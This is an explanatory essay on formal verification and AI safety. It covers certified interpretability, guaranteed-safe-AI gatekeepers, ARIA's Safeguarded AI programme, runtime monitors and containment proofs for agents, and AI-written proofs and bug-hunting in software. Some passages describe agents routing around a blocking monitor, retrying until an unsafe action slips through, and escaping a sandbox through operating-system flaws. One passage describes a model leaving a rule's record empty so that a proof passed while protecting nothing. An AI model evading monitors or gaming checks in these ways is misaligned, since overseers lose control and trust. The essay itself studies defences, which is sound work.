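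In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two components of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had assigned both components the same role, spotting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each would keep attending most to the same word if the numbers representing the sentence changed slightly. At the smallest change they tested, they could certify this for one component in all 60 test sentences and for the other in only one. This is useful to people studying how models work, but it is far from a safety guarantee. The changes Zhang and colleagues normally allow are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token (a word or piece of a word), so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. Their results for the whole model also rely on sampled estimates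 of the error, enlarged by a safety factor, whereas a full proof would need a guaranteed limit on that error.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one particular prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token answers, too many to check. But the model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The true risk is at least this total, so the method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. An upper limit requires random sampling, as with the email agent's failure rate, and would apply only to that one prompt.

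### Size and the meaning of "harmful"

There are two obstacles to extending these results to a proof that a chatbot is safe. The more obvious one is size, since language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. The National Academies judged that existing methods cannot scale to such models, and that still seems right. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic and predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

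The other obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", and faster verifiers would not change that. Robustness suits image classifiers because it requires only a rule about which changes to the input should not affect the output, not a definition of a correct answer. Even such a rule is hard to write for language, because a small edit like adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that researchers have no adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning.

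Judging the output is harder still, because whether a text is harmful depends on facts outside it. A paragraph about the fatal dose of a common drug may be what a nurse needs but dangerous for somebody in crisis. Nazeri and colleagues leave the decision to a classifier or a human moderator. That is reasonable for measuring risk, but any guarantee would then be about what the classifier flags, and would include any mistakes the classifier makes. Developers of AI agents can avoid part of the problem by checking an agent's actions instead of the network, because "no payment without approval" is much easier to define than "no harmful text".

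The definition is probably the more serious obstacle, because better methods and more computing power may eventually overcome size but cannot supply a specification.

### The case for certifying small components

Defenders of network verification can reply that many networks in safety-critical systems are small and have precise requirements. Examples include networks for aircraft advice and a set from Collins Aerospace that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. One requirement for the Collins networks is that the estimate should move in the right direction as the sensor readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks. Dolcetti and colleagues add that verification only has to be done once unless the model changes, so even a slow proof may be practical for a component that stays in service for years.

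A small verified network could also protect a larger unverified one. The competition's two sentence classifiers, from the safeNLP benchmark, have just 128 hidden units each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. One use proposed with the benchmark is to have such networks filter what reaches a larger model.

The researchers first used a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. They then generated rewordings of the sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A proof shows that the small network puts every point in the box in the same class. The two best verifiers proved this in 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Conversely, an attacker may find a rewording that falls outside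 the box, and the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified. The filter's guarantee is therefore much weaker than "no dangerous request gets through".

Small changes to individual numbers also describe most real hazards poorly. The National Academies note that a change in the weather does not correspond to a simple limit on pixel changes. One response is to train a second network to generate realistic changes and verify the two networks together. Six tools settled all 72 competition questions of this kind, which involved slanted handwritten digits. The proofs hold only for changes that the second network can generate, so somebody still has to check that these match the changes the system will meet in use.

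Certification is most convincing when a component has a few inputs with clear meanings. For example, the email agent's payment service might include a small network that uses the amount, the age of the payee's account and a few similar figures to score how suspicious a payment is. A verifier could try to prove that raising the amount never lowers the score. A proof would rule out one way for a thief to get a large payment past the check, but the five payments of $400 would still need a separate rule.

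## Can an AI system's actions be checked against a formal specification?

Even if a neural network is too large to verify, a smaller program can check its proposed actions before they are carried out. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued for requiring AI systems, even those nobody understands, to supply a proof of safety with each action they recommend. They called this the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at any task. A simple program can check a much more capable one because checking a proof is far easier than finding it, and a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code.

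### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates it.

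The robustness proofs for neural networks compared only a network's inputs and outputs, so they did not need a world model, which is a description of how actions lead to outcomes. Proving that a system follows a rule such as "nobody gets hurt" does require one, because the rule is about what happens after the system acts. The world model can give probabilities where there are good data and a range of possibilities where there are not, and the proof then has to hold for every possibility in that range.

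*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggested balancing a power grid as one application for an early demonstration. Suppose an AI controller has to keep a city supplied while clouds reduce its solar power. A line into the city can carry 500 megawatts (MW) and now carries 400. The controller proposes to send another 40 MW.

In the world model, the city may draw up to 50 MW more over the next five minutes, and the model assigns no probabilities within that range. A local power station also has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, which would put another 80 MW on the line. The specification requires the chance of an overload in those five minutes to be below 1 in 10,000.

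The controller submits its proposal with a proof. If the power station keeps running, the load is at most 400 + 40 + 50 = 490 MW, which the line can carry. An overload can happen only if the station fails, so the probability of an overload is at most 1 in 100,000. The verifier checks the proof and allows the action.

If the controller had proposed 70 MW, the load could have reached 520 MW even if nothing had failed, so the verifier would have rejected the proposal. It would have done this even if the city was going to draw only 10 MW more and the line could have carried the load. A cautious world model makes the guarantee easier to trust, but it also makes the system reject some safe actions.

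If the verifier refuses an action, something still has to run the grid. Dalrymple describes a design with a simple backup controller that only returns the system to a safe state. Before each action, the verifier tries to prove that the backup could still do this afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the proof from the previous step shows that it can recover the system. Each proof therefore has to cover only a short time ahead. On a grid, the backup might disconnect factories that have agreed to this in advance.

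Small errors in the world model can add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in any one step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 1 in 100,000 and a step every five minutes, this lower bound is 99.7% for a day and 35% for a year. The true probability may be much higher, since not every error in the model causes harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also want software to compare incoming data with the model's predictions and switch to the backup when they disagree.

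Some unnecessary refusals are unavoidable in theory as well as in practice. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if a system never makes a false claim, and people can rely on this, then a person can provably solve some problems that the system cannot. The result uses strict definitions and covers tasks such as planning and verifying programs. It limits usefulness rather than safety, because a verifier that cannot settle a case can still refuse.

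### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned three technical areas, each meant to answer a common doubt.

| Original area | What it would produce | The doubt it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A language and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
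| Machine learning | AI that helps write the models, finds proofs and controls complex systems verifiably | Such AI could not compete economically |
| Applications | Working systems in areas such as energy or supply chains | Nobody would use them |

Dalrymple also hoped to persuade the world's AI developers to use their most powerful systems only behind "gatekeepers" of this kind. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he argued that developers would have reason to cooperate if the approach could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

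In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area just before applications to run it were due to close. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

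ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, though it let existing projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director.

The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. One of its two areas builds open-source tools with which large numbers of AI agents can write formal models, specifications and proofs. The other applies these tools, starting with secure software. Ammann says the programme changed because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient to AI. A gatekeeper does little good if an attacker can use a model without one, and ARIA adds that rapid progress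 disproved its earlier hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

None of these reasons is a technical failure, such as a power-grid gatekeeper not working, so the change is not evidence that the original idea is impossible. But ARIA also dropped the funding round most likely to show that the idea works. The change counts more heavily against Dalrymple's political strategy, which required developers to accept gatekeepers voluntarily.

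Cybersecurity is also an easier place to start because a program's behaviour follows largely from its code, while a power grid's depends on weather, ageing equipment and people. Ammann still hopes to reach energy and transport later. Some of the tooling work now focuses on human-computer interaction, since people will have to read the specifications and assumptions even if AI writes all the proofs.

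### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have set out the main objections. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Before the landing, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the rover's software. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design just moves the problem, because developers have to show that the world model is accurate instead of showing that the AI is safe.

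In *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, like the figure of "up to 50 MW" for the city. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating a whole human body for years, and notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann would instead check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if the answer might be yes. This is a much smaller problem, although Ammann admits that it is still too hard today and that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test also covers only one kind of harm, since a DNA sequence could instead code for a poison.

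Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. This is an advantage, because a grid engineer can dispute the 50 MW figure. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need to predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a hostile AI needs only one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, using a model that people can audit.

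Dickson also criticises advocates for promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the 2024 proposal requires only a known limit on the risk, as in the grid example. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark, who defines "provable" safety in the talk *Provably Safe AI* as harm being impossible under the laws of physics.

### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues agree with their critics that "harm" is vague, and warn that a rough substitute for it may stop working once a capable AI optimises for the substitute. They therefore propose specifying less. For example, a grid controller needs a list of conditions to avoid, such as an overloaded line, rather than a theory of human welfare. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

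Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that machines for making DNA should be provably unable to produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered in a comment on Ammann's article that the machine need only check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. This check is easy to specify, but it leaves the difficult judgement to the board, and scientists who want a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

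Hatfield-Dodds complained in the same discussion that advocates cite narrow, well-understood uses when asked whether the idea is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. The criticism is fair, because a gatekeeper on a power grid doesn't restrain the same AI model when it talks to somebody. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow uses could add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do.

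### Do the measurements match the proof?

A proof about a physical system also depends on measurements. If a faulty sensor reports 400 MW when the line is carrying 450, a proof that allowed another 40 is still valid, but the load could reach 490 MW instead of the expected 440. For some threats, the necessary data do not exist. Dickson notes that mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that a model built from ranges of values needs much less data, and that monitoring can reveal when reality departs from the model. Monitoring works if it detects the departure before harm occurs.

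Dickson also asks how a machine's owner can know that it matches the one described in the proof. Checking might require taking it apart. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach includes hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. That helps if somebody alters the machine later, but the owner still has to trust whoever built and inspected it.

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper on the approach was less than a year old. That objection is weaker now, and ARIA's cancelled funding round would have been an obvious source of a demonstration.

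### Checking what agents do

Runtime enforcement for AI agents is a more modest approach that needs only a list of the actions the software allows and a set of rules about them, not a model of the wider world. The agent submits each action as a structured request, such as a payment with a payee and an amount. A monitor checks the request against the rules and a record of earlier actions, then allows it, blocks it or asks the owner.

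The monitor needs the record to stop the email agent from paying a false $2,000 bill in five payments of $400. If a rule limits payments to any one payee to a total of $500 in 30 days without approval, the first $400 goes through, but the monitor stops the second because it would bring the total to $800. A thief who gave five different payee names would still get the money, unless another rule covered new payees.

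*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. It describes runtime monitoring as the most mature form of enforcement. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. However, its guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences, so a longer series of permitted actions can still be harmful in combination.

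Dantas and colleagues identify writing the rules as the main bottleneck. Owners express their wishes in ordinary language, and a monitor needs them in a formal one. Language models can translate, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language had the right meaning. That language describes each possible action by what must be true before it and what changes after it.

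Most mistranslations are hard to spot because they follow the formal language's grammar, so the software accepts them. For example, "don't pay a new supplier until I've approved them" might become a rule that allows the payment once the owner has approved any supplier. The monitor would then enforce the wrong rule. The survey covers work from 2022 to May 2026, so newer models may translate better. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two versions of a specification disagree. The owner could then say whether the agent should pay an invoice from supplier B when only supplier A has been approved. Most people would find that easier than reading a formula.

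### The cost of blocking actions

A correct rule can make an agent safe without making it useful, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Dantas and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule.

Dantas and colleagues studied agents handling customer transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents found other unsafe routes. The study calls the resulting loss of task completion the "verifier tax".

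An imperfect monitor is also less effective against repeated attempts. If it misses 6% of unsafe actions and the misses are independent, an agent that tries ten unsafe actions has a 46% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.94¹⁰). To prevent retries, the monitor could return the task to the owner after the first refusal, but that would use up the owner's already scarce attention.

These figures show what can go wrong but are not reliable estimates of how often it does. The 5% alone does not show how much of the failure the monitor caused, since the agents might have failed many of the tasks without it. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main findings, each of which rests on one or two studies.

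### Proving the software boundary around an agent

The monitor is also software and may have bugs. Moon and Varshney (2026) addressed part of this problem in *Containment Verification* by proving that PocketFlow, a small agent framework, enforces its rules. An agent framework is the software that turns a model's requests into actions, such as opening files or using other programs.

The proof assumes nothing about the model's intentions or ability. At every step, the model may request any action that the framework recognises, including the worst one. The proof works by induction: the framework starts in a state that satisfies the rules, and if one state satisfies them, so does the next, whatever the model requests. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and converted the verified code into Python to run it.

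One agent framework has been proved to enforce three rules: the agent can read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. A more capable or more deceptive model cannot break these rules through the framework.

The main assumption is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework. If it can reach the internet by another route, or exploit a flaw in the operating system, the proof does not apply. The proof also depends on the correctness of the rules themselves, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that connects the model to the framework. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well.

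The value of the guarantee also depends on which tools are on the list. If one of them can run any command, the proof rules out very little. If one can make payments, the three rules don't limit the amount, though the same method could prove that payments stay under a set limit. The method could not prove that the agent's emails are honest, because that depends on what the words mean. Limits on an agent's tools can also reduce the damage from prompt injection, even if no one has proved that the limits hold.

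Moon and Varshney used Anthropic's Claude models to write the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny checked each part in under three seconds. In one test, the specification template did not match what the second agent did, and a model with access to the agent's code left the relevant record empty. A rule required every item in that record to be permitted, so with no items it was automatically true. The proof and three automatic checks for faulty specifications all passed, even though the rule protected nothing. When the model had to write the rules without seeing the code, it filled in the record, so the rule had something to check. Moon and Varshney propose a further automatic check for rules that never apply to anything.

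## Can software be proved free of exploitable flaws?

Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent framework assumes that the operating system underneath has no flaw the agent could use to bypass the framework. Most other protections against AI risk rely on a similar assumption. Approval screens, payment services and the servers that store model weights all depend on ordinary software, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can make it do things its owner has forbidden.

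Suppose a stranger sends the email agent a compressed invoice, and the agent passes it to a decompression program. If that program has a certain kind of flaw, the stranger can use the file to take over the computer before the model reads the invoice, however well the model resists prompt injection.

AI has made such flaws much quicker to find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Criminals can use similar models, and so could an AI agent trying to escape its sandbox.

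### How a program proof works

Take a simple compression program that replaces each run of a repeated letter with the letter and a count, so that "aaaab" becomes "a4b1". Its specification fits on one line:

*for every text x: decompress(compress(x)) = x*

The proof also needs a machine model, a mathematical description of what the computer does for each instruction. Suppose the program stores each count in one byte, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. On many machines, adding 1 to a byte that holds 255 gives 0, and the model must include this behavior.

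The proof works by induction on the length of the text. An empty text is compressed to an empty file, which is decompressed to an empty text. Any other text starts with *n* copies of a letter, followed by a remainder *t*. Because *t* is shorter than the whole text, we can assume that the program handles it correctly. The compressed file starts with the letter and the number *n*. The decompressor writes the letter *n* times, then restores *t*, which gives back the original text.

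This argument wrongly assumes that the byte always holds *n*. For a run of 256 letters the byte holds 0, and the whole run disappears. A tester who tried only ordinary English documents would probably never notice. But a proof assistant rejects the step unless somebody proves that *n* is at most 255, which is not always true. The programmer has to fix the code, for example by starting a new count after every 255 letters, before the proof assistant will accept the proof.

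A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, checks the proofs. Kernels can have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The kernel does not check whether the machine model is accurate. If the model allowed a byte to hold any number, the faulty program would pass.

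The specification is weaker than it looks, since a program that left every text unchanged would also meet it. It also covers only files that the compressor produced, whereas an attacker can write a file by hand. For security, the decompressor needs a further property: whatever file it receives, it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Failures of this kind, called memory-safety bugs, make up 70% of all security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

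A verified decompressor can still be vulnerable because of errors in the software it depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of the compression library zlib by fuzzing, which is automated testing with many generated inputs. The fuzzer found a write past the end of a block of memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run, which the proof assumed was correct.

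### What proofs used to cost

Before AI could write proofs, they took so much work that only a few projects could produce them. One was CompCert (2005), a verified compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the processor. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof and code in Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The operating-system kernel seL4 (2009) took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. It has roughly 8,700 lines of C, while an ordinary operating system has tens of millions of lines.

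Formal verification made the CompCert C compiler more reliable. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. A few were in the unverified parts of CompCert, but in six years of processor time they found no case in which its verified core translated a program wrongly. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

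DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme brought these methods to vehicles in the 2010s. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes how DARPA loaded the new software into a helicopter's flight computer and invited expert hackers to attack it. The hackers started with privileged access but failed to gain control. Engineers in the programme verified only the most critical parts and used seL4 to isolate them from older, unverified software, which is still the way to get a useful guarantee about a large system with the least effort.

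### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, tried to prove properties of software whose programmers had not planned for verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source projects. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library.

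The proved property is modest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes it as exiting normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check programmers insert to catch situations that should never arise). The proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 MB at 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library.

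According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. A fuzz test is a short program that passes any block of bytes to a library, perhaps as an image to decode, and a fuzzer runs it on millions of blocks. The proofs broadened the claim from "no crash on the blocks we tried" to "no crash on any block under 64 MB". The number of such blocks has more than 150 million digits.

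This avoided most of the work of specification, because "does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every library. But the proofs cover only functions that the fuzz tests call. And since Claude wrote the formal version of each test, a bad translation could produce a valid proof of something useless, like the rule about an empty record that Moon and Varshney found.

Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler. They still depend on Rocq, on a description of the RISC-V processor design and on a model of Linux, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time and have all their libraries built in. Most phones, laptops and servers use Arm or x86 processors, so most people don't run the compiled code that Claude verified. The proofs are still good evidence about the source code, because a mistake there would usually appear on every processor.

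The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. In one, a counter in a decompression routine could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that large, because small ones let them run many more tests. A third was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude also repaired bugs and then wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

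None of this shows that the libraries give the right output. An image decoder that turned every picture upside down could pass.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind set out to verify a more demanding property. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced on 10 November that AI agents run by a system called AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, a private messaging app, down to the machine instructions. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol.

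The agents proved that, under stated assumptions, outsiders cannot read or forge messages. They also proved forward secrecy, which means that a thief who takes today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Finally, they proved post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again after the thief loses access, because the two phones keep agreeing on new keys. This property gives no protection while the thief still has access to the phone.

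People were more involved in these specifications than in the fuzz-test project. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers used several models to translate Signal's security goals into formal statements, and that human experts reviewed every one. Agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million showing that the compiled program follows it. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review more closely.

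The project took four weeks, and the researchers spent most of their effort on the specifications. They wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of security specifications and descriptions of how an Arm processor behaves, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). That is one line for every 250 lines of proof. A small team can read that much, but it needs to read carefully because agents drafted the processor descriptions as well.

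The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they verified. To check that the specifications could detect a real problem, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into test copies. In both cases the agents proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. But a test on two known bugs does not show that the specifications would expose every important one.

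Much of Signal remains unproved. The verified program is a small command-line tool linked to libsignal, the library inside the app. The proofs cover setting up a one-to-one conversation and exchanging messages, but not the app itself. If somebody added code to the app that copied each message before it was encrypted, the proofs would still be valid.

They also leave out key generation. In 2008 the developers of Debian, a Linux distribution, discovered that a change to their encryption software had limited it to 32,768 possible keys of each type. An attacker could try them all, even if the rest of the cryptography was sound.

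Protection against future quantum computers is only partial. The main proofs about messages cover attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof shows that the initial handshake would stay secret from a quantum attacker, but this proof is symbolic, meaning it assumes the encryption itself cannot be broken and covers only attacks that bypass it.

Libnanews points out that the proofs assume the low-level cryptographic routines are correct. If they are not, a user's encryption can fail despite the proofs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptography, over a bug at that level in another verified library. The bug was in the layer the library uses to issue special processor instructions, and it corrupted the library's results. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of hardly telling anyone. A week later,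 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen that the company was revising its documentation to specify more precisely what its proofs cover.

Four weeks is also a poor guide to what the next project would take. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Signal's earlier verification work sped up the analysis, and that Google did the project for free and has not disclosed its cost.

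### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Most efforts to secure existing software still look for flaws and repair them one at a time. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI could find and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source code into which the organisers had inserted flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the inserted flaws, or 77%, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

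A patch in a competition counts as soon as it passes the tests, but in ordinary use the software's maintainers have to confirm the flaw, accept a repair and release it, and users have to install it. These steps soon slowed Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software. A critical brief from flyingpenguin (2026) noted in June that Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws, that people had verified 1,752 of them, and that Anthropic had shown fixes for just 75.

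Dividing 75 by 23,019 makes the programme look worse than it was, because nobody had yet confirmed most of those reports. But the later figures are not much better. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, describes a November review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About one in 23 was therefore marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, because some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

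The backlog is part of a wider surge. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

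Many flaws had been in the code for years before they were recorded, and finding them is progress if the repair reaches users before an attacker does.

### Which methods find the most flaws?

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a December experiment in which Anthropic compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. In a logic bug, a program breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and repaired versions behaved differently. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey.

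| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (running the code on unknowns instead of particular values) | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Fuzzing did badly partly because fuzzers mostly detect crashes, and a logic bug may give a wrong answer without crashing. The model found nearly every bug when given the rule, but about half when given only the code. The Signal researchers likewise found that the difficult part of their proofs was working out what the software should do.

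Newer models are also better at finding bugs. When they reviewed the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models had probably read about the older bugs in training. On the nine bugs that no model could recall, the three models found zero, one and five respectively, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The researchers also applied the methods to current software and found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the operating system. They found several dozen more in the compiler for Rust, a language many projects adopt because it is supposed to prevent memory-safety bugs. One of the Rust compiler bugs let it accept "safe" code that used memory the program had already freed. Many other safety arguments depend on these two tools working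 correctly, so a flaw in either undermines a large amount of software at once.

Formal proof can find bugs that a model's review misses. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of its Monad blockchain, says the work exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. This is a company's account of its own code, but it is plausible, because a proof must cover every case, including unlikely ones that a reviewer might skip. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that choose what to specify and then prove it, with almost no human labour. They produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems means little by itself, because agents can easily prove unimportant properties.

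Another option is to let strangers reach less of the code. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Claude examined 25 large projects for code that was exposed unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, a stranger could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether the owner had switched the feature on. The developers changed this in version 10.6. Closing off such code protects against every flaw in it, including those nobody has found, and leaves less to verify.

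### Flaws in the software that runs language models

The programs that load and serve language models have the same kinds of flaw. In 2024 Neil Archibald of the data company Databricks reported several memory-safety bugs in GGML, a library that many people use to run open-weight models on their own computers. The library read an entry count from the model file and multiplied it to work out how much memory to reserve, but didn't check whether the result had wrapped round to a small number. An attacker could therefore make a model file that overwrote memory when loaded and possibly gave them control of the computer. Fuzzing suits code like this because a fuzzer can alter the numbers in a file and try again thousands of times a second. A no-crash proof like those for the OSS-Fuzz libraries would also suit it.

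A proof that software never crashes would not have caught the flaws that Avi Lumelsky of Oligo Security reported in 2025. Several model servers, including vLLM and SGLang, accepted messages over a network and unpacked them with pickle, a Python feature that can run commands contained in the data. Developers had copied the risky code from one project to another. An attacker can use this flaw without crashing anything, because pickle is working as designed. A proof would rule out the flaw only if someone had thought to specify that network messages can never run commands.

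### Does AI give defenders the advantage?

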